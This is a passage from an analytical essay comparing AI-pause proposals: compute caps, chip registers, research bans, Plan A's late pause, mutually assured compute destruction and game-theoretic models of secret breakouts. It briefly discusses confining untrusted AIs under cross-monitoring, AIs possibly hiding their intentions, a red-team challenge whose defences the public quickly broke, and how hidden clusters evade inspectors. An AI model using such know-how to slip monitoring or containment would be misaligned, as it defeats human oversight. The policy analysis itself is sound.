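The technical body could make exceptions for work such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, including runs above 10^24 FLOP under supervision.

### Finding and watching the chips

Enforcing a limit on operations requires knowing who has the chips, so each government would have to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips in different places would count as one cluster if sufficiently fast connections joined them. Within 120 days, governments would submit a register of the location, type and number of these chips, with serial numbers where available, and they would update it every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval.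 A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction.

The figure of 16 comes from the training limits. At realistic speeds, an undeclared cluster of 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations, where monitoring begins, and about two years to perform 10^24, where the ban begins.

Scher and colleagues expect authorities to locate clusters above 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day ten and those above 100 by day 100. Finding the smallest would take up to two years, longer than the treaty's 120-day deadline allows. The researchers estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China, so sales records alone would miss many chips.

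Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to a declared data centre, and factories they could not monitor would have to stop production. Inside the data centres, inspectors would use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check that the owner had described it honestly. If none of this gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

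At first, the inspectors would need constant physical access. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. Scher and colleagues think robust monitoring built into the chips would take another two to five years to develop, plus installation time.

### Penalties and the end of the treaty

Each country would set its own penalties for companies and researchers, severe enough to deter them. A government accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. The Council could then order more monitoring, require the country to give up AI hardware or call for sanctions.

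As a last resort, any member with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence could take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks on the project, seizure of its chips and military strikes on its hardware. The member would not need the Council's permission, though the Council would review the action afterwards. Members could also take these actions against non-members.

The treaty is weaker when the suspect is the United States or China, because a surprise inspection would need the Council's consensus and either country could block an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure, the inspected state has no right to refuse. Both powers' intelligence services would keep investigating, and a veto would itself look suspicious. But a government that could not inspect would have to either leave its suspicion unresolved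 or act on incomplete evidence, possibly by force.

The treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have a multi-year record of solving the problems they set out to solve, and experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. By then, governments should also have strong controls against misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to continue development. These conditions are in the accompanying paper, not in the treaty's articles. Every Council member would have to agree to any change to the treaty, so one member could keep the restrictions in force after the others thought the conditions had been met.

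A country could leave with 12 months' notice. It would first have to hand over or destroy its declared clusters and its chip-making equipment, and it would remain subject to Protective Actions. Scher and colleagues cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions, to show how hard it is to deter withdrawal.

### How better algorithms weaken a fixed cap

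Suppose that inspectors find every chip and nobody breaks the rules. Better algorithms would still make a permitted run worth more every year. If the operations needed for a given capability fall by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years:

worth of a permitted run, in operations at the starting date = 10^24 × g^t

If algorithmic efficiency triples each year (g = 3), the estimate Scher and colleagues use, a permitted training run after three years would match one that used 27 times as much compute when the treaty began. With g = 6, it would match one that used 216 times as much. The same gains help anyone with a small undeclared cluster. The table also shows how long 16 H100s would need to train a model as capable as one trained with 10^24 FLOP when the treaty began.

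| Years after the start | Worth of a permitted run, g = 3 | Time needed on 16 H100s, g = 3 | Worth of a permitted run, g = 6 | Time needed on 16 H100s, g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 years | 1 | 2 years |
| 1 | 3 | 8 months | 6 | 4 months |
| 2 | 9 | 81 days | 36 | 20 days |
| 3 | 27 | 27 days | 216 | 3 days |
| 5 | 243 | 3 days | 7,776 | 2 hours |

A permitted run would match GPT-6 Astra after a little over six years at the lower rate and less than four at the higher rate. Both times would be longer if Astra's chips were faster than H100s, because the gap would be larger.

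The threefold figure is an average of past progress in language models, taken from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. It counts only the operations used in training, so it leaves out faster chips and the gains from using more compute at inference. A single advance can far exceed the average, as the transformer did. The sixfold rate is a harsher test of the treaty, since progress may be faster than its historical average.

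The table may also be too pessimistic about small runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Aaron Scher, June 2026) cites a finding that the benefit of several of the most important algorithmic advances depends on the scale of training. If some methods help mainly in very large runs, developers confined to 10^24 operations would gain less from them than frontier companies did.

The technical body could respond to algorithmic progress by lowering the limits, after testing models from monitored runs to see how much capability a given amount of training now produced. But at the threefold rate, it would have to cut the 16-chip limit to a third of its size every year to hold capability constant, and after about two and a half years the limit would be a single H100. Further cuts would reach ordinary computers. Barnett and colleagues put monitoring of consumer hardware in their lowest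 category of readiness, which means that no working prototype exists. Scher and colleagues doubt that such monitoring is possible and think it would be wrong to try.

They conclude that the treaty must slow progress in algorithms. They would ban research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. The ban would also cover research on better AI chips, better ways of making them, and methods for training one model across many scattered clusters, which would let a developer stay below the 16-chip limit at every site. Funding, teaching and publishing the prohibited work would be banned too. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would stay legal. Some work close to the boundary would also stay legal but would be monitored.

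They also worry that somebody might find an approach to AI that needs far less compute than today's neural networks, in which case counting chips would give almost no protection. They point out that people learn from much less data than current models do, which suggests that much more efficient methods exist.

### Whether governments could police research

Research leaves fewer physical traces than a data centre. Scher's June 2026 paper lists 28 ways to check compliance, but he is uncertain how well they would work together.

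The treaty's limits on research would be harder to enforce if researchers can test ideas with little compute. Peter Barnett, also of MIRI, studied the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers produced about half of them with less computing power than eight H100s. The treaty would leave clusters twice that size undeclared, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find them all.

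Developers report, though, that many methods that look good in small experiments fail in large ones, so they need bigger tests to learn which to trust. A secret group could generate ideas but would have more trouble finding out which ones improve a frontier model.

Inspectors could make those ideas harder to use. Under the treaty, runs above 10^22 FLOP on monitored clusters would be limited to methods on an approved list. If a group used its secret method at a large data centre, inspectors reviewing its code would see something unfamiliar. The group could still use the method on hidden chips, which makes finding those chips more important. Better training data would be harder to spot than a new algorithm, because techniques for proving what data a model was trained on are not ready.

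The small number of experts would also make limits on research easier to enforce. Scher and colleagues count roughly 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies, and a much smaller group, likely in the hundreds, may be critical to frontier work. Governments could interview these people, track where they work and place auditors in their organisations. Barnett and colleagues rated tracking key researchers as ready, but said defining prohibited research and monitoring researchers' work still needed significant effort.

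Most researchers would probably obey the law, and investors would leave the field. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its former level. If progress fell in proportion, then at 10% of the old effort a threefold annual gain would become about 12%, since 3^0.1 ≈ 1.12. After three years, a permitted run would be worth 1.4 times as much instead of 27 times. But the guess is speculative, and progress might fall by less than effort, because the most determined researchers would be the most likely to continue and might find the best remaining ideas first.

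Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would be most useful against secret groups. American financial regulators already pay informants 10% to 30% of the penalties they collect, and have paid more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could add asylum for informants and their families. For declared organisations, he favours software that reviews code and flags prohibited experiments, so that inspectors would see few trade secrets.

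AI that does the research could overturn much of this. Companies can run as many copies of an AI system as their chips allow, and an AI system doing research has no colleagues to confide in or career to protect. Once models can do most of the work, a secret project will still need compute but hardly any experts, who are the most promising thing to watch. No inspector would see experiments as small as those that Chen and colleagues' agents ran, although better methods for small models may not carry over to the frontier.

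Automation also makes some monitoring easier, because people object less to software reading everything an AI system writes than to software doing the same to a person. Companies already scan for prohibited uses of their models and could add AI research to the list. But a group with a capable model's weights and a hidden cluster could run it without any scan, so Scher wants governments to keep AI systems capable of research from being built or stolen. The longer governments take to agree on a treaty, the more likely such systems are to exist already.

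### The smallest project that inspectors could find

Hidden clusters limit how well both the training cap and the research ban can work. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, ask how large a hidden cluster must be before each part of a treaty stops working. They divide enforcement into three tasks: preventing prohibited uses of monitored chips, keeping new chips from being diverted to unmonitored users, and finding chips that are already hidden.

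They expect the first two to keep working well even if dangerous training comes to need far fewer chips. Inspectors who distrust a monitored data centre can shut off its power, and governments can halt the few factories that make advanced chips. Hidden chips get harder to find as clusters shrink, because a small data centre looks like any other building and there are many more buildings to check.

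Satellites can reliably spot a data centre that draws more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. In *Is a pause enforceable?*, a summary of their paper, Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the whole system would stop working below about this size if nobody is actively hiding, and that deliberate concealment could raise the threshold. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful about smaller clusters. They think that finding 10,000 chips is probably easy, are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. This is partly because governments can search their own territory using sales records and legal powers, though that works less well against a government hiding its own project than against a company.

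Using public records, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but located the buildings for only 15% of the total. Epoch wasn't trying to find every chip, and inspectors with legal powers would do much better. But even if they traced the 98.5% that the AI Futures Project expects, about 300,000 chips would remain untraced, enough for 30 clusters of 10,000, although many would probably be broken or scattered among small owners.

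A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would reach the treaty's upper limit in little more than a day. In a year it could perform about 3 × 10^26 operations, some 300 times the limit and nearly a third of the rough figure for GPT-6 Astra. The treaty could therefore ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, but it could not assure its members that nobody was conducting them. Inspectors could more plausibly rule out a secret project far beyond today's frontier, and even that assurance would weaken with better algorithms:

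- If efficiency improved threefold a year, a one-year run on the hidden cluster would match GPT-6 Astra about 13 months after the treaty began.
- If the research ban cut the improvement to 12% a year, the same cluster would need about 11 years.

These dates depend on Fithian's estimate and on the assumption that progress falls in proportion to research effort, but they show that most of the treaty's effect on projects too small for inspectors to find would come from the ban on research. That ban is also the part of the treaty that inspectors are least able to check.

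The limit on retraining existing models is weaker still. Sixteen H100s could perform 10^23 operations in about ten weeks, so an undeclared cluster of legal size could break this rule. The largest models might not fit on it, because the weights of a trillion-parameter model would fill most of its 1,280 gigabytes of memory before training started. But many strong open models are much smaller, and someone who already has the weights of a capable model does not need to repeat its original training run.

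### Which objections good inspections would answer

If verification worked as Scher and colleagues describe, critics could no longer argue that a pause lets a rival openly race ahead. American and Chinese companies would stop at the same level, and each government could see that the other's large data centres were running only permitted work. The objection that a pause pushes research abroad would also be much weaker, since researchers who moved would face the same ban in every member state and have no legal supply of chips elsewhere.

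The United States would still lose its technological lead under the treaty, as Scher and colleagues concede. Someone who thinks that this lead keeps the world safe would object to the treaty even if inspections were perfect. The treaty calls for sanctions, and ultimately force, against a country that refuses to join. Whether the catch-up objection holds against the treaty depends on whether members would carry out these threats.

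Under such a treaty, critics worried about a secret breakout have to ask less about what a rival gains by continuing than about how large a project could stay hidden, how fast it could advance and whether the other parties would have time to respond. Limits on chips and training cannot answer the objection about algorithmic progress, so the response depends on the research ban, which would be verified more through informants, interviews and intelligence work than through measurement.

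Verification does little about the compute overhang. Factories would keep producing chips, so the stock could keep growing, and a government that openly abandoned the treaty could use it. The Council could prevent this growth by limiting annual production. Scher and colleagues also considered closing the factories and destroying existing chips, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided that the extra safety was not clearly worth losing the use of existing AI. This makes the treaty less burdensome than the hardwired pause, but more dangerous if it collapses. A planned exit would carry less risk, because the single monitored project they propose would not have to use every available chip at once.

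Whether the treaty would stall safety research would depend on its research ban, since the compute limits leave ample room for experiments like those of Chen and colleagues, which need less than 3 × 10^20 operations for each fault. The technical body would have to decide which searches for better training methods counted as safety work, and either the United States or China alone could overturn its decision.

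## A US–China agreement that pauses late and keeps building data centres

Scher and colleagues would cap training in every member country as soon as their treaty took effect. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026, the AI Futures Project recommends a later pause. In the scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 and let AI improve under a shared limit until 2035. They then pause AI at the level of top human experts for five years and restart in 2040. They keep building data centres the whole time. Without the agreement, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030.

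According to Astral Codex Ten, the scenario assumes that the American government makes only good decisions, while other countries behave realistically and cheat when it benefits them. China signs partly because it is losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie. The project has some reach in Washington. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read the project's previous scenario, *AI 2027*.

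### How the agreement would work

The two governments would move nearly all AI chips into data centres that the other side's auditors could enter. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI 2027 project, the first installations would cost several billion dollars, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Each country would regulate its own companies, and the others could verify what those companies did.

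In the early 2030s, companies would train stronger models in these data centres, under a ceiling on capability that both countries raised at the same time. Most of the improvement would come from more compute, because the agreement would hold back better algorithms. Companies would have to publish their research, and a joint body would decide which algorithms were too dangerous to use.

By the mid-2030s the models would match the best human experts. The US and China would then stop developing more capable models and use huge numbers of the existing ones for alignment research. Nobody could be sure that these AIs were trustworthy, so safety would depend mainly on confining them. Their data centres would have such slow outside connections that copying a model's weights over the network would take decades, and AIs from other companies and countries would monitor everything they did. Astral Codex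 Ten accepts that these measures would not contain a superintelligence, so the pause would begin before one exists.

Pausing late largely answers the objection that a pause would stall safety research, but the world would first have to get safely through several more years of increasingly capable AI.

### Why not stop completely

The AI Futures Project calls a complete stop "Plan S". It told a reader of its announcement that Plan S was "a serious proposal" that might even be better than Plan A. It prefers Plan A because it believes no agreement lasts forever.

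Astral Codex Ten gives three reasons to use the pause within a decade or two. The most important is that the agreement might collapse. The nuclear treaties START and New START held for a few decades before they lapsed, and the 2015 agreement with Iran survived only a few years. If governments halted AI for fifty years and did nothing else, they would probably end up back in the original race. The second reason is hidden chips. The project calculates that if China hid 1.5% of its compute and used it as dangerously as possible, China would need more than a decade to start an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems rapidly build better ones. The third is that better chips and algorithms would make any limit harder to police each year.

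Plan A is stronger than Plan S against hidden projects as long as the permitted frontier keeps moving. A secret group using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open projects, so it would gain little by cheating. Under Plan S the frontier doesn't move, so even a slow project would eventually pass it. But Plan A loses this advantage in 2035, when its frontier stops for five years.

The choice between the two plans therefore depends on how long a US–China agreement would last and how useful stronger models would be for alignment. Someone who expects the agreement to last for decades has little reason to let AI become more capable in its first six years.

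### What happens to the chips if the deal collapses

In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson argues that Plan A could make a later race much more dangerous. Compute would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. Davidson uses the AI Futures Project's own estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If it would have taken a year in 2030, a collapse of the deal would shorten it as follows:

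| Year the deal collapses | Compute, relative to 2030 | Speed of the explosion | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 | 25 times faster | about 2 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 | about 600 times faster | less than a day |

The last row extends a rough estimate across four orders of magnitude, far beyond anything anyone has observed. Some steps in AI research may take days however many chips are available. Still, the direction is clear, and a training-only pause creates the same overhang.

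Under Plan A, algorithms would accumulate as well as chips, because companies would keep discovering ones that the joint body then banned. A government that left the agreement could apply all of these algorithms at once. More companies and countries would also acquire enough chips to attempt an intelligence explosion on their own, and each would have to worry that another might try first.

How much this matters depends on what would happen without the agreement. Davidson notes that if an uncontrolled race in 2030 would almost certainly kill everyone, a faster one could hardly be worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an intelligence explosion in 2030, and the risk of extinction was only 10%, then a failed Plan A could create a danger that did not exist before.

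### Mutually assured compute destruction

The AI Futures Project answers this with a plan to ensure that the extra chips don't outlast the agreement, which it calls "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and China would build its own in Canada, within American reach. Destroying a data centre in a third country is less likely to start a world war than bombing one on the rival's own soil. The chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the rival to keep running. If either country cheated, the other would stop the messages and destroy the data centres.

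Forethought doubts that enforcement would work quickly enough. If an intelligence explosion takes days, inspectors who find a violation after a week are too late. The cheating government could also copy its best model and algorithms out of the data centre before losing the site, and rebuild with a head start. It could prepare troops to defend the site or secretly disable the shutdown mechanism.

The greater difficulty is that a government might not carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence works because each side knows that if it strikes, the other will strike back. Under this agreement, the same fear would protect a country that cheated. If the United States broke the agreement, China could destroy the American data centres, but it would expect to lose its own in return. If China joined the race instead, both countries would keep theirs.

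China would have an additional reason to hesitate. Davidson reports that in 2040 it would hold about 20% of the world's active compute and the United States 35%. Both would also keep their old chips in storage, out of the other's reach, in their pre-agreement proportions. After mutual destruction only these chips would remain, and China would fall from roughly half of America's compute to a tenth. The threat is therefore weakest when the United States cheats.

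Destroying the data centres wouldn't be enough either, because chip factories and robots could soon replace them. Plan A would confine the factories and robots to zones that the rival could also destroy, so carrying out the threat might mean wrecking most of the physical economy. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. That would remove human hesitation, but a false alarm could then cause the same destruction, and nobody would be able to stop it.

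### A secret breakout as a game

Whether a threat deters cheating depends on how much a country gains by cheating and how likely its rival is to find out in time. Gan models this with a simple game in which a leader and a follower six months behind agree to a 36-month pause. The punishment is milder than in Plan A, because a country that discovers cheating only resumes its own development.

Each country assigns a value to four outcomes, which combine its chance of surviving, its share of control over the future and the cost of developing AI:

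| Outcome | Value to the country |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the rival doesn't respond | 3.2 |
| Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, both countries would race. If its rival pauses, a country's payoff is 3.2 from advancing and 2.5 from pausing. If its rival advances, the payoffs are 1.0 and 0.6. Each country therefore does better by advancing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer a mutual pause to a race.

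Monitoring changes the first comparison. A cheater that the rival catches in time gets 1.0, and one that escapes gets 3.2. If *p* is the chance of getting caught, cheating is no better than pausing when:

1.0 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p) ≤ 2.5

This holds when *p* is at least 32%. A fairly small chance of discovery is enough because the loss from being caught is much larger than the gain from cheating.

The rival must discover cheating within the response window, *w*, which Gan takes to be the time the follower needs to catch up with the paused leader. If monitoring uncovers cheating at an average rate of *m* times a month, the chance of discovering it within the window is 1 − e^(−mw). For a 32% chance, *m* must be at least 0.383/w. With a 12-month window, that is about 0.03 discoveries a month, so an inspector would take 31 months on average to find a violation. A six-month window requires twice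 the detection rate.

The countries must also agree to pay for the monitoring. A mutual pause is worth 1.5 more to each of them than a race (2.5 − 1.0), and neither will spend more than that on inspections. Gan sets the cost at 27 for each unit of *m*. Cooperation is therefore possible only when:

27 × 0.383 / w ≤ 1.5

The window must be at least 6.9 months. In general, the monitoring needed to deter cheating must cost no more than either country gains by cooperating.

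### Why time runs out

The capability gap stays the same during a pause that both countries obey, but the response window shrinks. Compute keeps growing, so a follower that starts cheating later has more chips and needs less time to catch up. Gan's calculations give these results:

| Months into the pause | Response window | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain left over for each country |
|---|---|---|---|
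| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The countries can sustain cooperation until month 18.9. After that, inspections could still deter cheating, but the countries would no longer find them worth paying for. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until month 31.8, when too little of the 36-month pause remains for a cheater to catch up before the scheduled restart. If monitoring costs twice as much, cooperation is impossible from the start. If a government needed two months to resume development after discovering cheating, cooperation would end in month 10.9 instead of month 18.9.

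Cooperation lasts longer under terms that make it more valuable. If both countries had to do the same amount of safety research, verified by inspectors, the pause itself would become safer and cooperation would last until month 25.5. A harsher punishment would also help. If mutually assured compute destruction left a caught cheater with a payoff of 0 instead of 1.0, and both governments believed the threat, a 22% chance of discovery would be enough to deter cheating, and cooperation would last until about month 30.

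At the minimum level of monitoring needed to deter cheating, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that chance to 10% at the start of the pause would take six times as much monitoring, which would cost more than three times what either country gains. A government that regards even one secret breakout as a disaster would not be satisfied with Gan's condition.

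The threat to resume development also becomes less believable as the race becomes more dangerous. At the 80% chance of catastrophe in Gan's simulation, the leader would rather keep waiting than join a race, and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and cooperation then works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Mutually assured compute destruction has the opposite weakness, because a government would destroy its own data centres only if it were convinced a race would be extremely dangerous.

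### Frozen compute and a five-year pause

The shrinking window comes from one term in Gan's equation for the follower. If the follower starts to cheat *d* months into the pause, its speed *v* months later is:

speed = a × e^(γ(d + v)) × φ + δ × gap

The first term is the follower's own research, which starts at *a* and grows at the rate γ as compute grows. The factor φ measures how much the follower's current AI helps with that research. The last term is diffusion, as in Gan's catch-up formula. The starting date *d* appears only in the exponent, multiplied by γ, so it drops out when compute is frozen and γ is zero. A follower that cheated in the fifth year would then progress as fast as one that cheated in the first month. With Gan's other numbers, the window would stay at about 15 months for as long as the pause lasted.

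In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months, which doubles research speed every year. If that continued through a five-year pause like Plan A's, the window would shrink to about one month by the end, and monitoring would have to cost about a sixth of the baseline to keep both countries in the agreement. Halving the cost would preserve cooperation for only about three years.

Plan A's compute would grow more slowly than this during its pause, by roughly 25% to 100% a year according to the AI Futures Project's figures. But the two countries would also be much more alike than in Gan's main example, since they would share their algorithms and China would have more than half as much compute as the United States. Between equals, drawing level means nothing, so Gan asks how large a lead a cheater needs for it to be decisive. If the answer is the progress of 12 months at full speed, his formula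 gives these limits for different rates of compute growth:

| Compute doubles every | Cooperation lasts until, at baseline monitoring cost | At half the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | month 12 | month 26 |
| 12 months | month 22 | month 48 |
| 18 months | month 31 | month 69 |
| 36 months | month 60 | month 134 |

A five-year pause is possible if compute grows slowly or inspections become much cheaper. If a six-month lead is decisive, cooperation at the baseline cost fails from the first day, even with frozen compute.

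These dates depend on several assumptions:

- Gan chose the values of the outcomes and the cost of monitoring without data. Different values would move every date.
- The game treats a follower that draws level with the paused leader as having won. In the simulation the leader still reaches top-expert AI first, after restarting on schedule, so a breakout would achieve nothing if only the final milestone mattered.
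- The leader's own opportunity to cheat stays fixed at 12 months. If it also shrinks as compute grows, cooperation may end at month 12.4 instead of month 18.9.
- Inspectors never raise a false alarm, and everyone can see what they find.
- A country that starts cheating can't stop, and the two governments never renegotiate.
- Compute grows at the same rate whatever the agreement says.

Gan thinks repeated renewals would make cooperation easier and false findings would make it harder. The central result depends less on the exact values, because the window shrinks as compute grows in every version he tried.

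One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed a variant of Plan A that restricts compute heavily and lets algorithms improve, and guessed that it could gain 15 to 30 years. Kokotajlo's team chose to allow more compute and restrict algorithms instead, because a larger model can reason in plain language that people can read, while a smaller one with better algorithms might reach the same ability through internal steps that nobody understands. Davidson agrees that extra compute is probably the safer way to improve AI, but leans towards starting without it because governments could add data centres later if better algorithms turned out to be hard to align. Demolishing data centres and factories that much of the economy used would be very hard.

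This variant has its own problem with secret breakouts, because improved algorithms, unlike chips, can leak to hidden projects. Freezing compute removes γ from Gan's equation, but a cheater would still speed up if it could copy better methods as they appeared.

### How high to set the limit

A late pause also leaves a cheater with less progress to make. Progress accelerates in Gan's scenario, so the first half of the progress from the Automated Coder to top-expert AI takes about 15 months and the second half only three. A cheater that starts from the halfway point would therefore need about three months instead of 18. Plan A would pause at the top-expert level, and in the AI Futures Project's default trajectory, AI goes from that level to superintelligence in about two months.

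A secret project would be slower because it couldn't use most of the world's chips. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, a project with 1.5% of the compute would work at about 12% of full speed and need roughly 16 months instead of two. It would also need the weights of a top-expert model. Plan A would guard these closely, but a government that controlled the data centre could take them more easily than a thief could.

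Negotiators could choose the limit by deciding how much warning they need. The 2015 agreement with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a nuclear weapon, so that other governments would have time to act. An AI agreement designed the same way might require two or three years between the permitted level and the dangerous one, since forecasts of AI progress are uncertain. If a better algorithm leaked, the agreement could tighten the limit by making companies delete their newest models or reducing the number of chips each could own.

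A lower limit would mean losing some of the help that stronger models could provide with alignment. The case for Plan A's limit therefore depends on top-expert AI being much more useful for alignment than slightly weaker AI, and on inspectors being able to detect cheating within months or even days, neither of which is known yet.

### Whether research should be public

Plan A would make nearly all AI research public. Anyone could see the training code, model designs and experimental results that a company's own researchers see, and run the same experiments. Only the weights, customer data and a few other things would stay secret. The aim is to let governments see what everyone is doing and ban anything that looks dangerous.

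The Planned Obsolescence blog post *total research transparency would be nice* describes how hard outside scrutiny is without such transparency. Its author helped to produce METR's report on the risk of losing control of AI at leading companies. METR had to justify each question in advance, company lawyers reviewed the answers, and the companies could remove whatever they wanted. METR could not ask open questions, such as how a company trains its models. A friend of the author compared the process to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owner about unlocked doors.

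If research were public, outsiders could look for problems they had not anticipated. Rules could also be less precise, because many experts would notice if a company followed the wording of a rule but not its purpose. Researchers at rival companies would have the knowledge and the motive to report it. Planned Obsolescence concedes that governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give away their most valuable secrets, and that the United States would lose much of its lead over China.

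Critics of the AI Futures Project's plan worry more about who else would learn those secrets. One commenter on its announcement argues that AI advanced quickly because researchers published their breakthroughs, including the transformer. The commenter warns, as Scher and colleagues did, that a breakthrough that worked on modest hardware would make controls on data centres almost useless. The commenter would let Chinese and American officials work inside each other's laboratories, require security clearances for advanced research and punish people who revealed it.

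AI Futures Project replied that limits on what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks, though it was open to stricter rules if governments supported them. Another commenter pointed out that if the US and Chinese governments both knew of a very efficient algorithm, each could run it in hiding without the other noticing. Secrecy would keep the algorithm from terrorists and smaller states, but it would not prevent a secret breakout by the United States or China.

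The disagreement depends largely on whether the best algorithms need large numbers of chips to be useful. One defender of Plan A estimates that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, but gives no source. If that is right, a small group could read everything published and still be unable to use most of it. Barnett's finding that many innovations took little compute to develop doesn't contradict this, because those methods may still need a large cluster to be useful. But the remaining 10% could be enough to undermine the agreement, and publication cannot be undone. Davidson suggests that companies could favour algorithms that work only at large scale and design their software to run poorly on any chips but their own, which would let governments keep much of the openness while giving hidden projects less to copy.

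## Objections that apply to every design

Critics can raise the following objections against all six designs, though they are stronger against some than others. Better inspections make cheating harder, but they do not settle when a pause should end, who controls the inspectors, what people lose while they wait, or whether governments will sign.

### Whether a temporary pause would end

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett divides past moratoria into those that were soon lifted and those that became lasting bans. Scientists and regulators soon lifted the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, a partial American moratorium on genetic screening in 2013, and the 2014 moratorium on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. The 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests became a treaty in 1963, and many countries still ban human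 cloning and the editing of heritable genes.

He puts the chance of an indefinite AI pause at between 10% and 50%. By this he means legal restrictions with no predictable end date that delay advanced AI by more than ten years compared with an unregulated market. Governments might make the ban indefinite from the start. They might extend a temporary one, as Germany did in 2011, when a three-month halt to nuclear power after the Fukushima accident became part of a complete phase-out. Or they might set standards that hardly anyone could meet, as he says happened with American nuclear plants.

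Matthew Barnett expects governments to extend a temporary pause by default. Nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is safe, especially if it might hide its intentions, so a rule that demands proof could last for decades. Governments might also fear lifting the pause because of the compute overhang. Designs that limit chips, such as the hardwired pause, would reduce that fear but would not make safety easier to prove. People who feared for their jobs might also fight to prolong a ban that its first supporters meant to be short.

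These examples are too few to support a numerical estimate. The nuclear test ban is a weak example because it covered only some ways of testing, and the nuclear powers kept testing underground. A lasting ban is not necessarily a mistake, since people may still have good reasons to forbid human cloning. The worry is that a pause would outlast the danger that justified it. Recombinant DNA research resumed once scientists had agreed on laboratory rules, but AI researchers have not agreed on anything comparable for superintelligence, which supports Matthew Barnett's pessimism.

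One reader replied that experts could find particular kinds of systems safe during a pause and regulators could then allow them, much as Manheim proposed. Matthew Barnett answered that he would accept permanent rules against dangerous AI if anyone knew how to write them. He objects to the usual kind of moratorium, under which nobody may build the technology until the moratorium ends. His argument is therefore much weaker against rules that governments loosen step by step.

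### How a treaty should end

Governments have little practice in writing exit conditions. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed eight agreements on weapons and the environment and found that none gives specific criteria for ending it altogether. They mainly set out how a dissatisfied member can leave. The record of the main arms treaties is mixed:

| Treaty | Stated duration | What happened |
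|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | About 14 years, then two years' notice | Ended after Japan gave notice |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years at first | Still in force; North Korea left in 2003, though many members do not recognise its withdrawal |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | Still in force; members accuse each other of violations |
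| START (1991) | 15 years | Later treaties replaced it |
| New START (2010) | 10 years, plus up to 5 | Russia suspended its participation; the treaty has expired |

A great power can usually leave a treaty if it wants to, so a pause that depends on an agreement between the United States and China looks at least as likely to collapse early as to become permanent. By contrast, a company cannot withdraw from a national law.

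Finke wants the conditions for ending a pause to reflect the risk, to be easy to verify and to leave governments enough freedom that they will join. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but it is unrelated to the risk, and companies can spend the last years of the pause preparing to race. Conditions based on safety progress would reflect the risk better, but companies with money at stake might meet the wording without making AI safer, and opponents of AI could stage incidents to prolong the pause.

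Safety tests can mislead too. In one case, testers spent 3,000 hours attacking an AI system, and no single tester got past its defences in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.

Finke recommends a five-year limit on training compute. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and harm to society. If the members could not agree on these conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or end it. A member could leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. The fastest that anyone has built a frontier data centre is about four months, so members would have time to respond if an outsider started to catch up.

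How long a pause lasts depends largely on what happens when members disagree. Under Finke's proposal, the limit ends unless members agree to extend it. This makes a permanent pause less likely but raises the risk of ending too soon, because a member that wants to race again only has to block an agreement. Under the MIRI draft, by contrast, a single Council member can prolong the pause. Raising the limit gradually, as Finke suggests, would at least reduce the harm from each disagreement.

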